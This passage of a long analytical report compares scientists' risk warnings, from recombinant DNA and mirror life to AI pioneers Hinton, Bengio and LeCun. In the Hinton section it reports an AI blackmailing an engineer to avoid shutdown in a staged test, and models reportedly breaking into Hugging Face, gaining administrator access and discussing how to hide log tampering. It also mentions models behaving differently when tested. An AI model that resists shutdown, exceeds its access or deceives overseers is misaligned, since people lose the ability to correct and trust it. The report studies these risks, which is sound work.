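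According to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015), Chargaff thought scientists had twice abused a nucleus, first the atom's and then the cell's, and had both times crossed a boundary they should have shied away from. He also asked whether anyone had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists' ambition and curiosity.

Stanley Cohen answered Chargaff's appeal to evolutionary wisdom. According to Time, he replied that people had been interfering with nature for centuries by breeding animals and using vaccines, and that evolutionary wisdom had also produced plague, smallpox and cancer. This refutes the idea that whatever evolution made is wise, but it doesn't address irreversibility, because a doctor can stop giving a vaccine. People who studied bacteria had a better reply. Releasing an engineered microbe is irreversible only if it survives,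 and early evidence showed that bacteria tended either to lose the foreign genes or to die. This made the disaster Chargaff feared less likely, though it would still be permanent if it happened.

Others dismissed Chargaff himself. *Kossel Todd Portraits*, a page on a Harvard website, suggests that he "became bitter", perhaps because he had missed the significance of his own base ratios, which James Watson and Francis Crick explained with the double helix. He was still making similar arguments in his eighties, and Science Musings' *Curiosity and boundaries* (1987) predicted that many scientists would dismiss his latest essay as "sour sentimentality".

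The charge of bitterness has some merit. Chargaff had been rude about molecular biology since well before anyone spliced a gene, so the new risk can't have been the only source of his hostility, and listeners should probably have discounted his alarm a little. But bitterness is a reason to check an argument, not a refutation of it. Anyone could check the claim about irreversibility without knowing how Chargaff felt, and Sinsheimer, who had no such grievance, was making much the same claim.

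### Wald and the Cambridge hearings

George Wald's objections were more practical and concerned a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build in 1976. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, enjoyed fighting the university and called public hearings. The first took place the day the NIH issued its guidelines and lasted until one in the morning. About two weeks later, the city council voted for a three-month ban on the experiments and set up a review board of local residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

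In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, Wald (1976) first objected to the speed of gene splicing. His Harvard colleague Matthew Meselson had just told the same audience that it was only a natural process speeded up, and Wald replied, "That's a lot of speeding up." He said a change of one amino acid in a protein takes about six million years, on average, to become the norm for a species, while gene splicers could move whole blocks of genes between distant organisms overnight.

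Wald also argued that no one could enforce the rules. The guidelines required insect control, but the Harvard biology building was full of little red Egyptian ants that nobody could get rid of. He also cited a report prepared for the NIH on Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for research on dangerous microbes, which had 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years despite very careful containment. He therefore wanted the work moved out of cities to one or a few national or regional laboratories, with steady monitoring of the staff. He said that scientists must be free to ask any question but must not endanger other people in answering it.

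The Fort Detrick figures, Wald's strongest evidence, show that microbes escape from good laboratories. They don't show whether a harmless bacterium becomes dangerous when it acquires a frog gene, because the workers there were handling organisms already known to cause disease. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, argued that it is hard for a microbe to become a pathogen because it needs many traits working together. He was so sure of this that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA, though the offer was mostly a stunt.

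The council extended its ban, and Wald debated both Meselson and David Baltimore. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that in January 1977 Wald was still serenely against the research, and that the mayor sought another 90 days but got only 30. By then the review board had heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. The board unanimously decided that the work could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the government's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council agreed in February, after a delay that The Economist's *One city’s concern* put at seven months.

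The board's review is a decent test of the accusation that the scientists wrote soft rules to suit themselves. If they had, a board of outsiders backed by a hostile mayor should have found the rules badly inadequate, but it found them nearly right. The board relied on experts for its facts, but it heard experts from both sides.

### Sinsheimer and the species barrier

Robert Sinsheimer was 55 in 1975 and ran the biology division at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he had spent years studying the DNA of a small virus and had helped Arthur Kornberg's group at Stanford make an infectious copy of it in 1967. In August 1975 he told American geneticists that humanity "had not yet earned the right" to try genetic engineering, because it could not foresee the consequences. *Tinkering with genes* (Dixon, 1975) also quotes him as saying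 that "there can be unwanted knowledge".

Sinsheimer's scientific worry was about crossing what he called an evolutionary barrier. Most species can't breed with one another, so genes rarely move between, for example, an animal and a bacterium. He thought nobody could predict the effects of routinely moving genes across that barrier, or how the new organisms would evolve. In his view, the NIH had dealt with immediate medical hazards but ignored ecological and evolutionary ones. He said nobody knew whether such a hazard existed, but that if one did, it would be irreversible.

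Berg and Singer thought Sinsheimer was inconsistent. Berg (1976) complained that Sinsheimer was campaigning against the research as too dangerous while seeking money to build a containment laboratory for it at Caltech. A week later, Singer (1977) complained that he was calling the guidelines inadequate while his own laboratory did what she and Berg regarded as recombinant DNA experiments. The second complaint is more awkward for him than the first, which is weak because somebody who fears leaks has good reason to want a better-sealed laboratory.

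Evidence eventually went against the idea of a natural barrier to genes moving between species. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that the worry had "substantially disappeared" as biologists found that genes do move between species in nature. These findings did not answer Sinsheimer's question about unwanted knowledge, which laboratory work could not settle.

### Watson changes sides

James Watson signed the 1974 letter at 46, but he seems never to have wanted a long pause. Distillations reports that he suggested the follow-up meeting at Asilomar partly to limit the delay. By the time it opened, he was calling himself a "jackass" for having signed. At the meeting he complained, "We can't even measure the fucking risks," and wanted the pause lifted with or without guidelines.

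Most of the people in the room took the lack of a risk measurement as a reason for care, but Watson disagreed. In a recorded recollection in *Dangers in the lab?*, he said that you shouldn't regulate without a quantitative estimate of the risk, because everyone can see the good that would come of the work. By 1977 he was calling the pause "a silly emotional response" and the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". He called the critics, including Wald, "kooks", "shits" and "incompetents".

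Watson estimated that the restrictions delayed work on cancer viruses by about four years and other work by about two. In *All for the Good*, an essay published in Time in January 1999, he offered a late-career reassurance at the age of 70. He called recombinant DNA perhaps "the safest revolutionary technology ever developed" and said he knew of no illness, let alone a death, caused by a genetically manipulated organism. Eight months later, a teenager named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial from a reaction to the modified virus that doctors had used to carry the gene. His death resulted from a medical treatment, not an escape from a laboratory, but it complicates Watson's sweeping claim.

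Watson's rule was never to postpone experiments with clear benefits because of dangers that nobody can quantify. But nobody can quantify a new danger until somebody has looked into it, so following the rule means going ahead when people know least. Following it in 1974 would have had a good result, but scientists would have made the same decision if the bacteria had been dangerous.

### Why officials relaxed the rules

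Evidence that the risks were smaller than feared accumulated quickly. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, was among the most worried people in the field in 1974 and spent much of the next few years building a crippled strain of *E. coli*. In 1977 he told the NIH that he had changed his mind, and that ordinary experiments with the standard laboratory strain posed practically no danger. That strain had lived in laboratories for decades and was bad at colonizing the human gut. NIH scientists tested one of the central fears directly and reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

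In February 1978 Berg drafted an update to his 1974 letter, reporting that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, because by then the pressure to regulate the research was easing. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, and none became law. The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

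Commercial and political interests, as well as evidence, influenced the loosening of the rules. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, scientists were lobbying hard, and the United States did not want to fall behind other countries. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that these interests shaped how people read the evidence, and that findings about one feeble strain were used to justify much broader deregulation. She is probably right that the rules were loosened somewhat more than the data justified at the time, though later data supported the change.

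### What the clean record can prove

Berg and Singer concluded in 1995 that the people who had expected no risk had been correct. Scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" without incident, and no one had documented a public health hazard from the technology. In a 2001 interview that Tirrell quotes, Berg said more bluntly that the concerns he and his colleagues had really believed possible "in fact, didn't exist".

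It took a long time before anyone could say that with confidence. Suppose each study had carried a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident, which would be alarmingly high. There would still have been a 78 per cent chance of getting through Berg's 250 studies without one. So his 1978 count, taken alone, was compatible with a very dangerous technology. A million experiments without an accident are another matter, since they put the average risk below about three in a million, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. (This assumes that the experiments were roughly alike and that somebody would have noticed the harm.)

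The precautions also make the early record harder to interpret. Until about 1979, scientists either did the riskier work in special rooms with weakened bacteria or didn't do it at all, so a few years without an accident might only mean that the containment worked. But researchers did the great majority of the experiments after the NIH had dropped most of those precautions, and containment can't explain why there was still no epidemic. The main reason ordinary gene splicing didn't cause the feared accident is that it was never likely to. The record is much weaker evidence about the experiments that Asilomar ruled out altogether, because work with dangerous microbes still needs strict containment.

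Whether the warning was a mistake depends on who gave it. In 1974, Berg's group said that nobody knew the risk and that scientists should postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed it. Both statements were reasonable given what the group knew, and the research that followed showed that the risk was tiny. Wald and Sinsheimer also based their warnings on how little was known, but they were still arguing for much tighter limits after the first useful evidence had come in. Chargaff's position was the hardest to challenge with evidence, because he objected to the whole undertaking and not just its risks.

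Berg wavered over his decision to speak out. When Jim Lehrer asked him on television in March 1977 whether he regretted it, he said that it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to do it again. He told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". As he got older, he became proud of Asilomar. He and Singer recommended handling other hazards the same way, with strict rules at first when knowledge is poor and prompt changes as it improves.

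### Mirror life and the return to Asilomar

The closest recent parallel is the warning about mirror life. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. No one has made one, and the scientists who issued the warning thought doing so was at least a decade away.

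In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a mid-career synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems largely work by recognizing molecular shapes, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image molecules, might evade all of them and spread through people, animals and plants. The group asked scientists not to create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not object to mirror-image molecules themselves, which may make long-lasting drugs. Adamala had held a federal grant to work towards a mirror cell, and she gave that work up.

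Two months later, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organize the meeting, told Distillations that he wanted to recover the feeling of 1975, when the science "was not yet settled" and experts were changing their positions. The organizers changed much of the rest of the 1975 model. They invited ethicists, social scientists, security specialists and students as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and AI on the agenda. Working groups issued separate appeals rather than trying to draft one set of rules overnight. One appeal asked that no one create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks.

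Institutions responded well to the warning. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, listed mirror life among its reasons for setting the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. Some researchers in the field were less supportive. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a distant possibility should not shut down useful chemistry. At meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, participants mostly debated how far short of a living cell scientists should stop.

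That line is harder to draw than Berg's was, and harder to move afterwards. After the seven-month pause of 1974, biologists could start with low-risk experiments and relax the restrictions as they saw the results. Researchers can get some evidence by testing mirror molecules against immune cells, but there is no low-risk version of a self-replicating mirror bacterium to start with. If the warning is wrong, it may therefore take a very long time to show that.

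## How deep learning's pioneers warned about AI

Scientists were warning about intelligent machines long before deep learning worked. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), was 65 when *Science* published his article on automation in May 1960. He pointed out that a draughts program could already beat the man who wrote it, and that a fast machine might finish acting before anybody could step in. He wrote that people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they give such a machine is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program, replied in the same journal that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, was 53 when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist,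 and it disturbed him that people confided in it. He argued that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent". Neither Wiener nor Weizenbaum changed policy, and neither had built anything like the systems that worry people now.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

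For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton thought artificial neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains. In early 2023 he decided that they were already better than brains in one respect. At Google, he had been trying to run neural networks on analogue hardware, which would use much less electricity, and the work made him notice what networks would lose without digital hardware.

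A trained network is a list of connection strengths, and any suitable digital computer can hold an exact copy of it. A company can therefore run thousands of copies at once and give each one different data. Each copy calculates how its numbers should change, and the computers average those changes and apply the result to every copy. If *w* is the shared list and *g₁* to *gₙ* are the changes that *n* copies propose, one step is:

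*w* (new) = *w* (old) + (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *gₙ*) / *n*

Copies of a large model can exchange a trillion numbers at a time. After an exchange the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from data that only one of them saw. Brains can't do this, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits.

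In May 2023, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the largest language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

The point about sharing is sound, and engineers already train large models this way. The comparison of sizes is weaker, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may have been better at storing facts without being better at learning from a few examples.

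Sharing explains how AI could come to know more than people do, but not why it would act against them. Hinton separates the risk of people misusing AI, which he says is already here, from the risk of "AI itself becoming a bad actor", as Fortune quotes him. He argues for the second risk in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), a long interview. He says that a useful AI agent, meaning a system that acts in the world, must be able to set itself intermediate goals, just as somebody travelling to America must first get to an airport. Staying in existence helps with almost any task, he argues, so a clever agent would try to stop people switching it off, even if nobody had given it that goal. He expects an off switch to fail because a much smarter AI could talk the person in charge out of using it.

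He cites as evidence a test in which an AI read emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair, then threatened to expose him to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which ran the test in 2025, designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to protect itself. The result shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often one would in ordinary use.

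An incident in 2026 is better evidence because nobody staged it. OpenAI models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) reports that the models gained administrator access and discussed how to convince people that they had not tampered with the logs. They did not try to take over anything larger, but they treated security measures as obstacles, roughly as the argument about sub-goals predicts.

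### What Hinton asks for

Most early reports said Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely. He later told Zhao, "I didn't leave Google just to speak freely." He said he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so that he could talk to the New York Times on 1 May 2023.

In March 2023, Bengio and more than a thousand others asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton, who did not want a pause at first, called the idea "utterly unrealistic" (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*) and told CNN that China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted companies to keep developing AI but put comparable resources into making it safe. That October he also asked governments to promise not to build battlefield robots (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024, he, Bengio and other researchers asked companies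 and public funders in *Science* to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

"I can't see a path that guarantees safety," Hinton told 60 Minutes in 2023, in an interview that Fortune (2024) recalled after his Nobel Prize. By August 2025 he had one idea, to build something like maternal instincts into AI. He argues that people will not be able to control a system much more intelligent than they are, so it has to want to look after them. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Evolution made her unable to bear the baby's crying and rewarded her for being kind to it. He thinks a superintelligent AI that could rewrite its own code would keep such an instinct, just as most mothers would refuse to have theirs removed. If one AI mother went rogue, other AI mothers would have to restrain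 it.

This answers the worry that an intelligent system would delete its restraints. But nobody knows how to train the instinct into a model, and one that has learned to sound caring may not care. Mothers also favour their own children, sometimes at other people's expense. Hinton has said that evolution made humans loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe", so an AI with copied instincts might protect only one country's people.

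In the same 2025 interview he proposed a way for rival governments to cooperate. Each country would have a research institute that tested safety techniques on that country's best AI, and the institutes would share the techniques without revealing how the AI worked. No government wants AI to take over, he reasoned, so their interests align on this even if they compete on everything else. The plan depends on his view that making AI benign is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. That is doubtful, because safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which made ChatGPT much more useful as a product. A government might well refuse to share a similar technique.

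Hinton's tone hardened in 2026. In May he told a New York audience that competition between companies would produce AI that was not nice to people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). At a conference in Geneva, he called for strict regulation and complained about the huge sums spent on persuading the public that rules would hold back progress, Black Belt News Network reported. Early in November, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported his warning that it might take a major catastrophe before governments regulated AI properly. He worried that AI could shut down financial systems or power supplies, and that a gap between rich and poor could tear society apart.

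He told Channel 4 News later that month that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, though people could still do a lot to prevent it. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He was glad that Anthropic was at least talking about the dangers, but was not convinced by its argument that it should keep developing AI in case China got there first.

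In 2023 Hinton himself had argued that a pause would fail because of China. Believing the danger is closer is a good reason to want a slowdown more, but it doesn't make one easier to arrange. He also told Zhao that countries would not cooperate on making AI smarter, because each wants the smartest AI. A slowdown would require them to hold back on this, and he has not really explained how to get them to agree.

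Hinton's best-known number, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about thirty years, also needs careful reading. He compares forecasting AI to driving in fog, where a driver can see tail lights clearly at 100 yards and not at all at 200, and he says that ten years ahead is "much too far" to predict. The figure is therefore closer to a statement that he finds disaster quite plausible and can't rule it out than to a forecast in the usual sense.

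### Bengio's change of view

Bengio had worried for years about automated weapons, job losses and biased data, but thought human-level AI was probably decades or even centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, as many researchers did. Over the following months he grew more impressed by how well it handled language. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that human-level AI might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He has said that thinking about his grandson's future made the risk hard to put aside.

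In May 2023 Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but he thought telling people they were doomed would not help. "He's kind of a pessimistic person, and I'm more on the optimistic side," he said of Hinton, according to Fortune. The first dangers Bengio cited were also less exotic, such as people using chatbots for disinformation and cyberattacks.

Since then Bengio has put much more work than Hinton into institutions. After Britain held the first global AI summit in November 2023, governments asked him to chair an expert review of the evidence, roughly like the reports that climate scientists write for the United Nations. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and the backing of 30 countries. A second followed in February 2026. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how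 well the safeguards work, and describes, for example, models that behave differently when they detect a test. It makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments to accept. It only just meets the definition of a warning used here, because Bengio makes his demands elsewhere.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. By then he had come to think that the danger lay mostly in building AI agents, and LawZero is working on an alternative he calls Scientist AI. It would have no goals in the world. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. People could use it to find medicines, for example, or to check an agent. When the agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the computer would block the action if that probability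 exceeded a set limit. Early in 2026 Bengio said the work had made him much more optimistic.

Hinton would like a superintelligent AI to care deeply about people, while Bengio would rather it had no goals of its own. Bengio's plan is easier to test, because researchers can compare the AI's probability estimates with what happens. But it has a commercial problem, because customers want work done and not just described, and companies are selling agents to do it. The AI that checks an agent's plans must also understand them at least as well as the agent does, which may make it about as hard to build.

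### LeCun's reassurance

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. In the late 1980s he developed networks that could read handwritten digits, so he helped build the technology as much as they did. He was 62 when Hinton left Google and has been reassuring people about AI ever since. In June 2023 he told journalists that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

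LeCun's first reason is that language models are not on the way to human-level intelligence. They learn from text, and he thinks they lack a proper model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. To support this, he estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in around 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. That is some fifty times the amount of text developers were then using to train a large language model. He has also said that people need at least the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worry about controlling superhuman AI.

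Hinton partly agrees. He told Zhao that an AI with a camera and a robot arm would learn about the world much more efficiently, but he thinks text alone is enough in principle. He also pointed out that raw pixels are a long way from useful knowledge, whereas people have spent thousands of years packing ideas into words. If he is right, we learn little by comparing how many bytes of visual data and text an AI or a person takes in.

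LeCun's low opinion of language models has since become somewhat harder to defend. In May 2026, Lichtenberg recounts, an AI proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. LeCun can fairly answer that a proof consists of symbols and requires no grasp of how a cup falls off a table. But the models that broke into Hugging Face did not need that grasp either, so a system can be dangerous on a network even if it is worse than a cat at moving around a room.

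His second reason is that he thinks the urge to control others came from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, so engineers would have to build it in. Hinton's point about sub-goals is a direct reply, because an agent with no desire for power could still seek it to help with its task. LeCun's answer to that is a design he calls objective-driven AI, in which a system can only take actions that serve the goals people set, within guardrails it cannot remove. When Hinton proposed maternal instincts, LeCun wrote that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years, and named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails. The two men agree more about the remedy than about the danger. Someone would still have to specify those goals and guardrails correctly, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

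LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. This is a reasonable view of most technology. The disagreement is over whether anyone could still fix the design after the first serious failure. Hinton said in October 2026, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

For most of this dispute, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building language models and releasing many of them for free. He left at the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs, a Paris-based company that raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He now has a financial interest in his claim that language models are not enough, because the company's prospects depend a good deal on whether he is right, but he had been making that claim for years before the company existed.

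### The joint statements

The best-known joint warning is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list of signatories, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but LeCun did not. The statement showed that concern about extinction was respectable. It names no law, budget or limit and commits its signatories to nothing, which is why people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it.

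The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, was much more demanding. Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories called for a prohibition on developing AI that beats humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or how to measure consensus. Signing it was still a big step for Hinton, who had earlier called a six-month pause unrealistic.

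Two more appeals followed in autumn 2026. In September he and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper warning that AI which automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems builds a better one. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the group urged governments to act while they still could. In October the two men and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to keep a record of containment failures. This is the most practical of the four requests, because its signatories specified the type of model and what the body would do, and governments could agree to it without settling whether superintelligence is near.

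### How companies and colleagues responded

Company leaders have often agreed with the warnings and then carried on building. By September 2026 they were becoming more vocal about the risk themselves (Euronews, *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown*, 2026), and they made another appeal at the start of December (Euronews, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*, 2026). These calls are more than Hinton got from the industry in 2023. But each company would rather slow down with its competitors than alone, and investors do not seem to mind the warnings. Kennedy notes that investors eagerly bought Anthropic's shares even though its chief executive had talked about AI wiping out humanity.

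Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026 that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and called the 10 to 20 per cent figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 10 per cent risk is small, but it doesn't address Huang's complaint about where the figure came from. In the podcast interview, Huang also said that AI labs that lack control of their systems should not release them, so he accepted some of Hinton's practical conclusion.

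Some of Hinton's sharpest critics in 2023 were colleagues who thought he was worried about the wrong thing. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said he was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography that were already hurting people "to worry about something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, objected to his timing. Aidan Gomez, whose company Hinton had invested in, had helped invent the design behind ChatGPT as a 20-year-old intern. He called such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do and thought they were harming practical efforts at regulation.

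Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized neural networks, attacked Hinton's description of AI in June 2026. Hinton had been saying that companies were creating new beings, and he believes current systems already understand what they say and are conscious. Marcus wrote that "LLM [large language model] researchers are NOT creating beings." He said they were making "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would say, and that sounding like a person is not evidence of an inner life.

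Marcus has the stronger argument on machine consciousness. Hinton's case for it depends on an unusual account of what "subjective experience" means, and he admits that most people think he is crazy about it. But an agent can break into a computer, copy itself or resist a shutdown whether or not it feels anything, and the argument about sub-goals doesn't involve consciousness. Lichtenberg is therefore wrong to suggest that much of the urgency goes away if Hinton is mistaken about beings. Hinton would probably do better to drop the word "beings", because it invites people to argue about the less important question.

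### Hinton in Dublin

On 13 November 2026, the leaders of the European Union's 27 member states met in Dublin for their first dedicated strategic discussion of AI, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). They invited two outsiders: Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Hinton, who was 78. Hinton spoke about safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society. Very few of the nuclear scientists got access like this, and those who did, like Niels Bohr, had to keep quiet about it.

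Hinton had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. Then he heard lectures by Paul Christiano, a much younger safety researcher, who thought it might happen within the next 18 months. "That is scary," Hinton said, as quoted in Danish in Sanganee's article for the tabloid B.T. The article's headline was that AI will kill us in three years, which Hinton did not say. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, did keep Hinton's condition that this would happen if people could not control AI.

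The leaders had different priorities. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agenda put competitiveness first and that much of the discussion was about how to catch up with the United States and China. *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (Euronews, 2026) describes talks on building a European AI industry while developing the technology responsibly. A dispute about who should represent Europe in peace talks over Ukraine also took up much of the attention (Euronews, *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders' first AI summit*, 2026).

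*Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026) reports that the meeting ended without any new binding financial commitments and that the leaders agreed to discuss AI again in February 2027. The results it lists are about investment, computing centres and Ukraine, and include no safety measure. One informal meeting could hardly have produced a treaty, but Hinton was also asking for AI to slow down when most people in the room wanted Europe to move faster.

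### Access, attention and policy

| Warning | Access to decision-makers | Press attention at the time | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's interviews, 2023 | Governments were already meeting AI companies | Worldwide | A global summit and safety institutes, with many causes |
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Heads of three leading labs signed | Worldwide | No direct change |
| Bengio's safety reports, 2025 and 2026 | Governments commissioned them | Some | Shared evidence, no binding rules |
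| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | An open appeal | Wide | No prohibition |
| Containment letter, 2026 | An open appeal | Some | No international body so far |
| Hinton in Dublin, 2026 | Met 27 heads of government | Wide | No safety measure; more talks in 2027 |

The warnings quickly drew attention from the public and from governments. Within a week of Hinton's first interviews, the rapper Snoop Dogg was repeating Hinton's claim that AI was not safe, and Hinton said "Snoop gets it," according to Daniel. The White House called in the heads of the main AI companies that same week. When Britain announced a summit for November, Fortune wrote that governments had heard Hinton and the others "loud and clear." At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

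It is hard to say how much of this was due to the pioneers. ChatGPT had reached the public only months earlier, and officials could see AI's progress for themselves. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, two years before Hinton's warning. The main effect of the pioneers' warnings was probably that ministers could mention extinction without embarrassment.

They had less influence over decisions that would cost companies money. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio backed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. LeCun and much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. The United States did not endorse Bengio's second report.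 Most of the companies Hinton wants to slow down are American, but his relations with Washington are unlikely to improve, since he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" in the Guardian in October 2026.

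## Whether warnings come mainly from older scientists

Hinton's fame can make older inventors who worry about their work seem like a distinctive type. That might mean that most warnings come from older scientists, or that an older builder is more likely to warn than a younger one. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. Suppose a technology has 1,000 builders, 900 of them under 60. If 1 per cent of the younger builders and 5 per cent of the older ones warn, the public hears from nine younger builders and five older ones, even though an older builder is five times as likely to speak.

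### The ages of sixteen warners

The table gives each person's age at their first prominent warning, calculated from their date of birth. It includes two people not named earlier. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Ilya Sutskever was one of the two graduate students who built the 2012 image network with Hinton, and later co-founded OpenAI.

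| Person | Warning | Age | Post at the time | Builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Franck | Report, June 1945 (secret) | 62 | Head of chemistry, Chicago project laboratory | Yes |
| Leo Szilard | Petition, July 1945 (secret) | 47 | Physicist, Chicago project laboratory | Yes |
| Niels Bohr | Newspaper article, August 1945 | 59 | Head of a physics institute, Copenhagen | Yes |
| Albert Einstein | Interview, November 1945 | 66 | Retired | No |
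| Hans Bethe | Magazine article, 1950 | 43 | Professor, Cornell | Yes |
| Joseph Rotblat | Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 46 | Professor, London | Yes |
| Hyman Rickover | Testimony to Congress, 1982 | 82 | Admiral, three days from retirement | Borderline |
| Maxine Singer | Letter to the National Academy, 1973 | 42 | Researcher, National Institutes of Health | Borderline |
| Paul Berg | Letter to *Science*, 1974 | 48 | Professor, Stanford | Yes |
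| Robert Sinsheimer | Speech to geneticists, 1975 | 55 | Head of biology, Caltech | Borderline |
| Erwin Chargaff | Letter to *Science*, 1976 | 70 | Emeritus professor, Columbia | Borderline |
| George Wald | Article and hearings, 1976 | 69 | Professor, Harvard | No |
| Timnit Gebru | Paper on language models, 2021 | About 37 | Recently out of Google | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pause letter, March 2023 | 59 | Scientific director, Mila | Yes |
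| Geoffrey Hinton | Interviews, May 2023 | 75 | Just retired from Google | Yes |
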